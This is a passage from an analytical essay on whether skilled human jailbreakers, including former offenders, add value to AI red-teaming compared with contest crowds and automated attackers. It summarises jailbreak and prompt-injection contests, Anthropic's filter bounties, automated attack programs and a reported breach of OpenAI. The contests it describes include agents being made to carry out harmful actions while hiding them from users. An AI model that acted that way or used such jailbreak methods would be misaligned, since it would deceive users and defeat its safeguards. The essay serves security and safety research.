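Brett Johnson's criminal experience is much better established. He helped run ShadowCrew, an online forum where criminals traded stolen card numbers and false identity documents until US authorities shut it down in 2004. After his arrest in 2005, he became an informant for the Secret Service but kept committing tax fraud while working for the agency, as Wired reported in 2007. He went to prison and later became a speaker and adviser on online crime. Helping run ShadowCrew taught him how criminals find and judge one another.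 Companies have paid for that knowledge, but the public evidence of how much fraud it has prevented comes mostly from Johnson and those companies.

Sam Antar left more work that others can check. He was the chief financial officer of Crazy Eddie, a New York electronics chain whose managers deceived investors by overstating its profits and inventory. He pleaded guilty and gave prosecutors evidence against his cousin Eddie Antar, the company's founder. He later published criticisms of other companies' accounts, including those of the retailer Overstock.com, which afterward restated its results. Anyone could check his arguments against the company's filings. But Antar was also a trained accountant, and accountants with no convictions find errors in company accounts too.

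### Why the famous cases mislead

Famous cases make hiring former offenders look more successful than it is. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a group by only the members who remain visible.

Suppose 100 companies each hire a former offender. Ten of the hires excel, seventy do ordinary work and twenty go badly. The ten who excel all give talks and write books. Only two of the failures reach the newspapers, because the other eighteen employers don't want customers to know. Someone who collects the public cases will find ten successes and two failures and put the success rate at 83%. The seventy ordinary hires, whose cases would be the most informative to a prospective employer, won't appear at all.

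Fortune's 2015 article shows how such a sample comes about. The magazine looked into what had become of six of the "most infamous hackers of the 1980s and 1990s". Their crimes had already made them famous, and fame helps a consultant find clients. Coverage can also be biased toward failures, because a spectacular betrayal makes a better story than twenty years of competent testing. Who counts as a success also depends on when the article is written. Barry Minkow, a fraudster who became a fraud investigator, looked like a success until he offended again.

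Employers' hiring standards distort the comparison further. Marc Maiffret, who co-founded a security company after breaking into Pentagon computers as a teenager, told Poulsen that applicants with a criminal record "need to be twice as good". If other employers apply the same standard, the former offenders who get jobs will on average be better than their colleagues, even if they learned nothing from crime. Some of the colleagues with clean records will be former intruders whom nobody caught. Goggans said many companies hired such people and ignored their past.

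### What bug bounties show about outside hackers

Data on bug bounties avoid some of these problems because they include people who found little as well as the most successful. They show how much outsiders find, how much this varies from person to person and what it costs, but not what a criminal past adds.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) compared reports from staff and outsiders for two web browsers. Outsiders supplied 12,221 of 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium, the software Google Chrome is based on, and 1,837 of 6,066 for Firefox. The two groups found different kinds of flaws in different parts of the software. In Chromium, for example, staff most often reported errors in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, while outsiders most often reported errors in which it uses memory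 it has already released.

For *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018), Votipka and colleagues interviewed 25 software testers and white-hat hackers, who look for flaws with permission. Both groups followed similar steps but got different results, and the interviews suggest this was largely because the hackers had seen a wider variety of flaws. People can get this experience legally through competitions, bug bounties and jobs on different products.

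Atefi and colleagues also tested, indirectly, the claim that hackers find what criminals would find. They identified 37 flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had exploited, and these differed from the flaws outside hunters reported. In Firefox, 62.5% of the exploited flaws had the highest severity rating, compared with 25.8% of those outsiders reported. The samples are small, and much of the gap may exist because attackers have little reason to use minor flaws. Still, a talented outsider with no criminal aims may search in places that criminals ignore. A former offender might be better at choosing where to look, though nobody has tested this on the same software.

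How much depends on a few stars? Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public bounty programmes on the HackerOne platform. The number of flaws found rose slightly faster than the number of people looking:

flaws found ∝ (number of hunters)^1.10

A programme with twice as many hunters would therefore have about 2.14 times as many finds. Popular programmes may also have started with more flaws, so the extra hunters may not have caused the difference. Some hunters found far more flaws than others, but no one found most of the flaws in a programme, and each hunter found new ones less often as they continued. Zhao, Grossklags and Chen similarly concluded from a study of the Chinese platform WooYun that the whole community mattered more than a few experts, according to Campus Technology's *Research Examines Role of White Hat Hacker Community*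 (2015).

A hacker can rank near the top of a whole platform while finding only a small share of any one company's flaws. Walshe and Simpson's *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* found that the top 100 users of HackerOne had made 40,690 of its almost 72,000 submissions, or about 57%, and the top five alone had made nearly 10%. The most productive hackers may spread their work across many companies. On a rival platform, Bugcrowd, the ten leading hackers had contributed to an average of 118 programmes each.

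Submission counts also exaggerate some people's talent, because many trivial flaws may be worth less than one serious flaw. On HackerOne, a critical flaw earned $7,924 on average and a low-severity flaw $225. In *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities*, Ruohonen and Allodi (2018) found a large productivity gap between hackers on another platform, which they thought was probably due to differences in knowledge and the use of automated tools.

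These findings make it less clear that a company should hire a star hacker. Maillart and colleagues criticised Uber for using its bounty programme to identify hackers to hire. They argued that hackers complement one another because each has particular skills and finds few new flaws after applying them. If so, a company would gain more from attracting new hackers than from keeping its best ones. However, an employee can read internal code and test each new version as engineers write it, and so might keep finding flaws for much longer than an outsider.

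Bounty programmes have also found many flaws for roughly the cost of one developer. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) found that over three years Google paid about $580,000 for 501 Chrome bounties and Mozilla about $570,000 for 190 Firefox bounties, or roughly $1,160 and $3,000 each. The programmes produced 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Rewards averaged $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, while a developer on a browser security team would have cost about $500 a day, as Network Computing reported. These sums exclude the time staff spent reading reports and repairing the flaws.

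Walshe and Simpson reached a less dramatic result with data from 2018 and 2019. The average HackerOne programme cost $83,950 a year and was expected to yield about 156 valid reports, 13 of them critical. Hiring a software engineer in London cost about $65,000 in the first year. But a software engineer is a weak benchmark, because the realistic alternative to a bounty is a security specialist, who would cost more and find more.

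*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) analysed 957 flaws that 487 outsiders reported to Google in 2023 and 2024. In July 2024 Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most important systems from $31,337 to $101,010. Outsiders found about six flaws in that category in the 18 months before the change and about 20 in the six months after it. Total finds rose much less, and Wang and colleagues estimated that doubling the average reward would bring in only about 20% more flaws.

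The change attracted a small number of very productive people and led Google's existing hunters to turn towards more valuable targets. It didn't bring in a large number of new participants, and most newcomers still found nothing. Google also launched a separate cloud bounty that October, which may account for some of the increase. Even so, the company got more work out of elite hackers without employing them or asking whether they had broken the law.

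Trying to keep skilled hackers in a bounty programme can make it look a lot like employment. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) discusses proposals to restrict programmes to invited hackers, pay them more for each successive find and give them grants even when they find nothing. Trail of Bits, itself a consultancy, saw little difference between this and paying a consultancy to review the code. It has an interest in the comparison, but a grant that doesn't depend on results is close to a wage.

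### Skill, experience of crime and knowledge of criminal markets

Success stories tend not to distinguish between three assets that a former attacker might bring. Attacking skill is the ability to get past a defence. Experience of crime means knowing what it is like to plan and commit an offence, including which targets seem worth the trouble and what might deter an offender. Knowledge of criminal markets means knowing what stolen goods sell for, who supplies the tools and how buyers decide whom to trust.

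A person can have attacking skill, a criminal record or inside knowledge of a criminal market without having the others. The members of the L0pht were skilled attackers with no known crimes. Johnson knew a criminal market from the inside, but that doesn't make him an expert at finding software flaws. Charlie McMurdie, who once led Britain's national police cybercrime unit, said in *Is hiring a hacker ever a good idea?* that some of the offenders she had dealt with were "not that clever". They could cheaply buy what they needed, such as a ready-made phishing kit for stealing passwords through fake messages. She thought they were sometimes useful for explaining their motives, rather than for their technical ability.

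Most testing jobs require only skill at attacking systems. Someone can look for flaws in a browser or jailbreaks in a chatbot without ever having committed a crime. Experience of crime is more useful to a bank deciding which step of a scam to disrupt, or to a trainer teaching staff to recognise a con artist. Knowledge of criminal markets helps investigators who monitor illegal forums, and anyone judging how much a model would help a criminal who can already buy a phishing kit.

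Detectives, undercover officers and researchers who study illegal forums know some of what former offenders know. Former offenders' knowledge also goes out of date. ShadowCrew closed more than twenty years ago, and a person who left crime then needs other sources to describe today's prices and tools.

An employer can often get what it needs from a former offender by asking questions. McMurdie suggested that organisations talk to low-level attackers to understand how they think, instead of hiring them for their technical skills. A former fraudster can explain in an afternoon how a gang chooses its victims, without access to the company's systems.

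## How much the best human jailbreakers add to AI testing

Public contests give the best evidence of how much people differ in their ability to break AI models, because organisers record both failed and successful attempts. In these contests, a small minority does most of the attacking, and a handful of people can change a test's result. It is much less clear whether others could have replaced them. No published results separate participants by criminal record or by whether they had jailbroken public models without permission.

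### Skill and persistence

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the contest described earlier, 464 people attacked 13 models. To succeed, a participant had to make an agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, keep the agent's final reply from revealing it. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the top 50 participants, about 11% of the total, made roughly 88% of the attempts and had roughly 88% of the successes.

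If the same 50 people led both counts, which is likely but not certain, the figures work out like this:

| | Attempts | Successes | Attack success rate | Attempts per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | about 239,000 | about 7,600 | 3.2% | about 4,800 |
| Other 414 | about 32,600 | about 1,040 | 3.2% | about 79 |

The leaders succeeded no more often per attempt than everyone else, but they made about sixty times as many attempts. The paper attributes the pattern to "a small number of skilled participants", though persistence would explain it just as well. The leaders' success rate may understate their skill if they spent more of their time on the hardest models, where even excellent attackers usually fail. Persistence is also worth paying for, because successes against each model rose roughly linearly with attempts throughout the contest.

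In an older experiment, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues did try to separate ability from effort. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), they paid 324 American crowdworkers to make Anthropic's early models misbehave. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks. The researchers assigned workers to models at random and then estimated how effective each person was. Some were much better than average and others much worse.

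Workers who wrote many attacks did not always write good ones. The main group earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, and some of them reused one insulting template with a few words changed each time. Ganguli and colleagues also tested the models informally and found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowd's data, so outsiders are not always more inventive than people who know how a model was built. The models of 2022 were far easier to fool than today's, so the experiment is better evidence that attackers' ability varies than of how much it varies now.

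### Four people and their attacks

Some attacks in the Arena worked in many scenarios, and these are the best sign of rare skill. In a sample of 2,679 successful attacks, the organisers found five families of nearly identical texts that had worked in at least three scenarios. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest family, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three other people each wrote an entire smaller family, and these worked in eight, seven and five scenarios. Nine people contributed to the remaining family, which worked in only three scenarios but on nine models.

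Suppose a company had picked 20 of the 464 participants at random for its red team. The chance of including at least one of the four people who had a family to themselves would have been:

1 − (444/464 × 443/463 × 442/462 × 441/461) ≈ 0.16

The first fraction is the chance that the first of the four is among the 444 people the company leaves out. Each later fraction is the chance that the next person is also left out, given that the earlier ones were. So the company would have had about a 16% chance of recruiting at least one of the four, and a 4% chance of recruiting the person who wrote the largest family. It would have needed to recruit 74 people to have an even chance of including at least one of the four.

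This calculation makes a strong case for looking for exceptional people, but it depends on two doubtful assumptions.

The first is that the company chooses at random, which no sensible employer would do. If all four were among the 50 most active participants, and the company drew its 20 recruits at random from those 50, its chance of including at least one would rise to about 88%. The paper's figures don't establish that the four were in that group, but if they were, a company could have found them by looking at who took part most, without considering anyone's history of breaking rules.

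The second assumption is that nobody else would have found the same weaknesses. The organisers grouped attacks into families by similar wording, and two people with the same idea will rarely write it in almost the same words, so each family will tend to have one author. The broad strategy behind the largest family appeared in 9,263 attempts across the contest, which succeeded 3.7% of the time, only slightly above the overall rate. The idea was common, and the family's author probably added a good version of it and the patience to try it everywhere. Someone who wrote an equally good attack but tried it in only two scenarios would not appear in the analysis.

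An employer should also care about which models a person has beaten. The sample included only 44 successes against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest. Those attacks worked between 44% and 81% of the time when the organisers tried them on the other models. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. One success against a strong model can therefore be more useful to a developer than many against a weak one, although every success counts equally towards a participant's total.

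### Contests with too many winners

Gray Swan had run a larger contest in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as its main sponsor. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model failed in every scenario at least once.

Five people tied for first place with 924 "unique breaks" each, and the organisers ranked them by speed, according to Gray Swan (2025). That may have been the maximum score, because 924 is what someone would get by beating 21 models once in each of 44 scenarios. Gray Swan's announcement gives no maximum, but mentions that two of the 22 models joined late. If 924 was the maximum, the contest could not measure how much better any of the five might have been. The person in tenth place had 835, which is 90%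 of the leaders' score.

Ranking the contestants by prize money gives a different order, because the organisers also paid for other things, including being the first to beat a particular model in a particular scenario. The contestant who came fourth won $9,262, the most in the top ten, and the one who came tenth earned more than the one who came fifth. Before recruiting "the best" jailbreaker from a leaderboard, an employer needs to decide whether it wants the person who finds the most flaws or the one who finds them first.

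The contest also showed how easily other people can reuse a good attack. The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that were not in the contest. Most of the models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries. A developer can therefore keep testing with a good attack after the person who wrote it has left.

Stored attacks do go out of date. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's centre for testing AI (CAISI), argues that security tests have to change because real attackers keep adapting to new defences. CAISI sees human contests as a way to keep up. This is a reason to keep bringing in skilled people, though not necessarily the same ones.

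Skill looks much more common when the tasks are easier. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, studied a ten-day contest that HackerOne ran with the training company Hack The Box in September 2025. Of 504 registered teams, 217 solved at least one of the 11 tasks, and the researchers counted only these teams as active. The median active team solved ten tasks, and 72 teams solved all 11. The paper calls this top group "elite", but about a third of active teams is a large share for that label. Excluding teams that solved nothing also makes the share look higher than it should. Of all registered teams, 14% solved every task.

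Nearly all the active teams solved the introductory task, but only 74 solved the last and hardest one, and all but one of those 74 had solved at least ten tasks in total. Almost any competent contestant could probably find plenty of flaws in a company's poorly defended chatbot. Paying extra for the very best people makes sense mainly when no one else can break the model.

### Anthropic's two tests of its filters

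Anthropic has tested one of the stronger defences, a pair of filters called Constitutional Classifiers, on two groups of people. One filter screens the user's messages and the other screens the model's replies. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples it generated from written rules about what the model may and may not discuss.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test, an invitation-only bounty. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people based on their available time, experience and evidence of ethical judgement. About 183 actively took part. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to all ten.

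The participants worked for an estimated 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400, and filed 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions, even though an answer counted if it had half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all their reports. Sharma and colleagues believe that participants earned the highest scores mostly by exploiting weaknesses in the grading rather than by defeating the filters.

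One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers investigated and found a bug that let a short stretch of text through after the filter had flagged it. Although the report didn't count as a jailbreak of the filters, it revealed a real flaw in the system. Tallies of jailbreaks leave out useful findings like this one.

Anthropic then opened a demonstration version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Its web page about the project, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. A chart caption gives 339 as the number who passed the first question, so more people may have tried. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two days.

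One of the four entrants, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, used what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. Anthropic considered another entrant's method borderline. The other two used several different jailbreaks to get through the levels, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic had offered $30,000 in prizes but paid $55,000 after deciding to reward all four entrants.

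The week-long test with an open crowd and the two-month test with hundreds of vetted testers differed in too many ways to show that the crowd did what the vetted testers had failed to do, or that vetting keeps out the best people.

| | Invitation-only bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 405 invited, about 183 active | 339, perhaps more |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours in two months | 3,700 hours in a week |
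| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry after a graded report | Automatic grading during the attempt |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

The most important difference may have been the defence. The prototype in the bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. A filter that strict will stop many attacks, but no company could sell a product that refused so many harmless questions. Anthropic had since developed a version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than a model without filters, and the public seems to have faced a system like this.

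The public also had more help, because an automatic grader showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough, so they could adjust and try again at once. Anthropic pointed out that a real attacker would have to test the model's instructions by following them, which would be much slower and harder. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. In normal use, it could fix them as soon as it noticed an attack.

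Still, the demonstration shows how much can depend on a few people. Without those four entrants, Anthropic would have reported that its filters had survived the week. Their absence would hardly have changed an average score, but a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release cares most about the single best attack.

The result doesn't prove that the winning team had a rare talent. Imagine 339 equally skilled participants, each with a 1 in 339 chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

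1 − (338/339)^339 ≈ 0.63

A group of equally skilled participants would therefore produce at least one winner about 63% of the time. The real participants surely differed in skill, but a single win can't show by how much. To tell skill from luck, a developer would need to see the same people succeed repeatedly against new defences. If luck plays a large part, the developer would do better to recruit more people than to compete for one top performer.

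### What predicts skill

The best performer in Gray Swan's original Arena, which opened in September 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the lawyer happened to be good at tricking models. He thought an undergraduate from a non-technical field could also become "pretty competent" without years of experience. Both remarks fit Pliny's view that jailbreaking is mostly intuition.

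Research on AI attackers hints at what the intuition consists of. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) compared language models' success at jailbreaking other models with their scores on academic tests. Success correlated more strongly with scores in the social sciences than with scores in science and mathematics. The paper suggests that good attackers may rely on psychological insight and persuasion. However, the correlations were all high because more capable models do better on almost every test, and language models may not succeed for the same reasons as people.

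Knowing which tricks work is also part of the skill. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared attacks that experts built from a set of known components with attacks that combined the same components at random. The experts' attacks succeeded more often against every model. But on the two weakest models, they succeeded in the same subject areas as the random ones, so the experts seem to have exploited known weak points in those models more effectively without finding new kinds.

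Some valuable findings don't require a jailbreak. The organisers of a red-teaming event at DEF CON asked for flaws that the model's published documentation failed to mention. A researcher at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, first won a smaller bounty with an ordinary jailbreak. The researcher then won the grand prize for the best single submission by showing that the model would confidently summarise laws that did not exist, which made the model unsuitable for legal advice. The researcher attributed the win to an understanding of the task, a general knowledge of language models and a sense of which failures would hurt people, and concluded that safety testing needs experts in the relevant subjects.

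These results offer no evidence that breaking the law makes someone better at this work. The winners whose occupations are public include a lawyer, a policy researcher and a security engineer at a games company. But three people are too few to prove much, and their jobs don't rule out a criminal record or a history of jailbreaking without permission. Former offenders may also avoid contests that could expose their identities, so the results may underrepresent them.

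### How much depends on the instructions

A good brief can make one tester look more talented than another, and simulations by Feffer and colleagues show roughly how large this effect is. The researchers turned five real briefs into 45 versions and gave each one to the same AI attacker.

The attacker succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. It succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Success rates were 18.0% with short instructions, 14.9% with medium ones, and 19.2% with long ones. Naming a broad category of harm worked best for physical harm and threats to people's autonomy, while the most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm. The main patterns held when the researchers used a more advanced model as the attacker.

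People may respond to a brief differently from the AI attacker. An experienced jailbreaker might ignore a poor brief, while a novice might follow it closely and miss everything outside it. The examples and definitions also came with the original sets of instructions, so something else about those sets could explain part of the difference. Even so, rewriting a brief takes little effort, so a company disappointed with its red team should try that before concluding that it needs more talented people.

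A contest score gives an employer only limited evidence of how well someone would do as a red teamer. Participants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena knew which harmful action to cause and could read the agent's earlier conversation before they attacked. On the job, a red teamer may first have to work out which harms are worth testing and gather the background information, and someone who excels at the contest may be only average at those tasks.

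### From contests to jobs

Employers already recruit from these contests. The top ten in Gray Swan's 2025 challenge won fast-tracked job interviews with Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. Croft reports in *Agent Red-Teaming* that Gray Swan has hired or contracted more than fourteen Arena winners. One of them, known as Clovis Mint, who was among the five tied at 924, became a red-team engineer at Gray Swan while also working in application security at the games company Blizzard. The relaunched Arena offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and Gray Swan may invite the best performers to work on tests for clients.

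These hires lend some support to Ira Winkler's claim that, for any given offender, he could find thirty people with the same skills and no criminal record. In the 2025 challenge alone, ten people scored at least 90% of what may have been the maximum. Gray Swan could judge their ability from work they had done with permission, although a leaderboard doesn't show what else they have done.

The supply of people who can do the most difficult testing may be shrinking. Fredrikson told Kahn that testing agents takes much more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The Arena's online community grew to about 15,000 members and has not shrunk, but he said that keeping them engaged took a lot of effort. A company that needs someone to attack a complicated agent might not find thirty suitable people, even if it accepts people with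 criminal records.

The contests also leave out people who refuse to compete, as Pliny did when Anthropic offered cash, so the results can't show whether the best independent jailbreakers are better than the winners.

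## Whether automated attackers make skilled humans unnecessary

Contests compare people with one another, but a company considering a rule-breaker also has to compare that person with software. The company gains nothing from the risk of recruiting them if they find only what a program would have found overnight.

The developer in the earlier invented example expected a jailbreaker's findings to be worth $200,000 more than the next-best candidate's. Suppose an automated attacker would find 90% of that extra value anyway. The jailbreaker then adds only $20,000, which still justifies granting an access tier with an expected loss of $10,000 but no longer justifies one with an expected loss of $50,000.

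### People and software against the same defences

The most direct comparison is in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested with fixed lists of old attacks or with generic software. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

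The program compared with people used guided trial and error. One language model wrote candidate attacks, and another scored how close each came to succeeding. The first model then received some of the earlier attempts with their scores and wrote new ones. The program had up to 800 tries at each scenario.

To test human attackers, the researchers ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, including $8,000 for the winner. Participants tried to hijack AI agents through prompt injection in 40 challenges. They could watch an agent's reasoning and actions, but the organisers didn't tell them whether a defence was in place.

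People and the program both attacked 29 of the same scenarios, each of which paired a task with a particular model and defence.

| Attacker | Scenarios beaten |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best of the three people who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search program | 69% |
| The other two who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

The best individual beat only about two more scenarios than the program did. The crowd did much better than either, but it had many chances at each scenario, while the program had a single run. Nasr and colleagues expected repeated runs to help the program significantly because its results varied a lot. If each run had an independent 69% chance of beating any scenario, two runs would beat about 90% of them (1 − 0.31²) and four runs about 99%. The real gain would be smaller, since a scenario the program fails once is probably harder than average.

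Nasr and colleagues cautioned that participants in an open contest range from experts to beginners, and that some spam the system with submissions, perhaps using a script. Their average success rate is therefore a poor measure of how often a skilled attacker would succeed. The researchers published contest results for 30 pairings of a model with a defence. In 23 of them, fewer than 10% of submissions succeeded.

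Counting attempts doesn't give a fair comparison either. A program may make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person and still finish sooner. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others. They had a harder task than the program, because the contest gave them more points for shorter attacks and none unless the agent also completed its user's original request.

The program nearly matched the best individual, but the crowd beat both. These results weaken the case for taking a high risk to recruit one gifted person, but they don't support replacing a whole crowd with one run of a 2025 program.

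### What happens as models improve

Attackers and targets have both become more capable since that contest. For *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, researchers tested more than 600 pairings of language models, with one model trying to jailbreak the other in the manner of a human red teamer. They found that success depended on the capability gap:

capability gap = attacker's capability − target's capability

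More capable models made better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The researchers used this pattern to derive a curve that predicts how often an attacker will succeed against a given target.

On an invented scale, an attacker rated 60 has a gap of +10 against a target rated 50. If the developer replaces the target with a model rated 70, the gap becomes −10 and the same attacker will usually fail. The developer can avoid this by upgrading the attacker too, possibly to an unguarded copy of the new model. Developers can't upgrade a person in the same way, and according to the paper, human attackers may become ineffective against future models.

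That warning extrapolates from models to people. The experiment didn't measure where any human falls on the curve, and a general measure of capability may miss whatever makes someone exceptionally good at jailbreaking. People also learn, and they can use the latest models as tools. But if the pattern holds for people, a jailbreaker's record against last year's models will be a poor guide to what they can do next year.

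The capability gap also matters for models already on sale. As freely available models improve, they become better at attacking older systems whose defences have not changed. A developer therefore needs to keep testing its old models as well as its new ones, and software is better suited to that work than an expensive specialist.

### The cost of breaking a leading model

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to break four leading models. Its researchers divided known jailbreaks into components, built a toolkit that automatically recombined them, and then sent the models several hundred thousand prompts (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, a looser test than "nearly all".

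Finding an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain tested cost $58. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times the figure for Grok.

If FAR.AI's toolkit can break a model for $58, the developer needs to fix the flaws and doesn't need a famous jailbreaker to confirm them. FAR.AI said that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack for which defences already existed. A model that withstands the toolkit is a harder case, because FAR.AI tested popular techniques and deliberately held some attacks back. Its price reflects how hard a jailbreak is to find with its tools, and a gifted person with a new idea might find one for much less.

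Expertise also made a difference, multiplying the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten for some models, according to FAR.AI. This probably exaggerates how useful experts are to a developer, because many jailbreaks can share one weakness, as the earlier comparison of expert and random attacks suggested.

The toolkit also relied heavily on human work. Some of its successful attacks used components from public forums and code repositories, so independent jailbreakers may be supplying automated attackers with ideas. Anyone can use what the jailbreakers publish, including a company that hasn't hired them.

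Software has begun to devise attack strategies as well as individual prompts. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) describes a Microsoft system in which an AI coding agent studies why its last attacks failed, rewrites the program that generates them, and keeps the change if the score improves. In a test against GPT-4.1, the agent's average success rate in the later rounds was 46% when it could adjust only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add new attack templates, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program.

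The agent produced two sets of 200 test prompts for $116 in about 15 hours. On models it hadn't practised against, one set succeeded 17 percentage points more often than the best existing collection of jailbreaks. But an existing collection is a weak benchmark for human skill, because a skilled person would adapt their attacks to each model. The agent's new methods also mostly combined techniques the researchers had given it.

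### AI agents against professional testers

AI red teams increasingly have to test the computer systems around a model, and software has done well at this too. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for flaws in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals received $2,000 each and had up to ten hours of active work. The researchers scored each finding on severity and technical difficulty.

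The best agent setup, a version of the researchers' own system ARTEMIS, came second with 95.2 points. The winning professional scored 111.4, but had scouted the network before the formal test began. ARTEMIS coordinates several agents that investigate different leads at once. One professional noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it. ARTEMIS can avoid this lapse by immediately assigning another agent to the server.

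The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. A cheaper version cost $18 an hour and beat five of the ten people. But only 55% of its reports were valid, compared with 82% for the more expensive version, and eight of the professionals filed no invalid reports. An employer using the cheaper version would have to pay someone to weed out the invalid reports.

People and agents also missed different flaws. Eight professionals found a serious flaw that required using a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS handled badly. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals abandoned because their browsers couldn't load its web page. Most of the 49 flaws the professionals found were each found by only one or two of them, so even a very good tester would have missed many.

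The researchers then gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about four flaws it had missed, and it found each one at least once. Lin and colleagues concluded that the agent's main difficulty was recognising where a flaw might be, rather than carrying out the attack. A person with good instincts could therefore make such an agent much more effective without doing most of the technical work.

Ten professionals are too few for firm conclusions, and most commercial tests last one or two weeks. The university's staff also knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. But the agents used models from 2025, so the results probably understate what agents can do now.

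### Hacktron and OpenAI

A break-in at OpenAI in July 2026 shows what skilled people can do with a newer model. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), who work for the security company Hacktron, report that they took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and used one to reach the company's internal code. They proved they had access by submitting a harmless proposed change.

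The people made the plan, suspecting that OpenAI's public forum might offer a way into its other services. They knew from earlier work that the forum software was hard to attack directly, so they chose to examine a component it relied on. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to inspect that component, and the model found that some security fixes were missing. The team combined the resulting flaw with a fault in OpenAI's login system and reached the internal code less than 72 hours after the first discovery. They spent under $3,000 on AI usage, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems*.

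OpenAI fixed its side of the problem within about 14 hours of the first report and later paid a $6,500 bounty. It said the payment was only for the flaw on its side, because its bounty rules explicitly excluded testing the forum, which another company hosted. By 6 November, OpenAI had announced that it was working with Hacktron to test its connections to outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). OpenAI evidently didn't see breaking the rules as a reason to reject the team.

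This is a single success reported by a company that sells security testing, with no count of the ideas that failed. The model might also have found the route alone. But OpenAI had powerful models of its own and had still left the route open.

OpenAI has since sought more outside help. On 2 November it announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would work alongside its own staff, using OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's defences. It also raised its top bounty to nearly $172,000, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). Publicity may be part of the motive, but OpenAI would have little reason to offer so much if it expected its models to find everything.

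### How people and machines might divide the work

Software is already better than people at high-volume, repetitive testing. It can try thousands of variations, repeat old attacks on every new version of a model and run overnight. A company that recruits a talented jailbreaker for these tasks is wasting its money.

Judging harm is harder to automate. Automated attackers sometimes raise their scores without achieving anything, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. The first grading rules Gautam and colleagues tried often failed to distinguish discussing a dangerous subject from helping someone do harm. After they rewrote the rules, their three AI judges' agreement with human labels rose from 71% to about 90%. Software can therefore do much of the routine grading once people have decided what counts as harm. That decision takes subject knowledge and good judgement,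 which people skilled at jailbreaking don't necessarily have.
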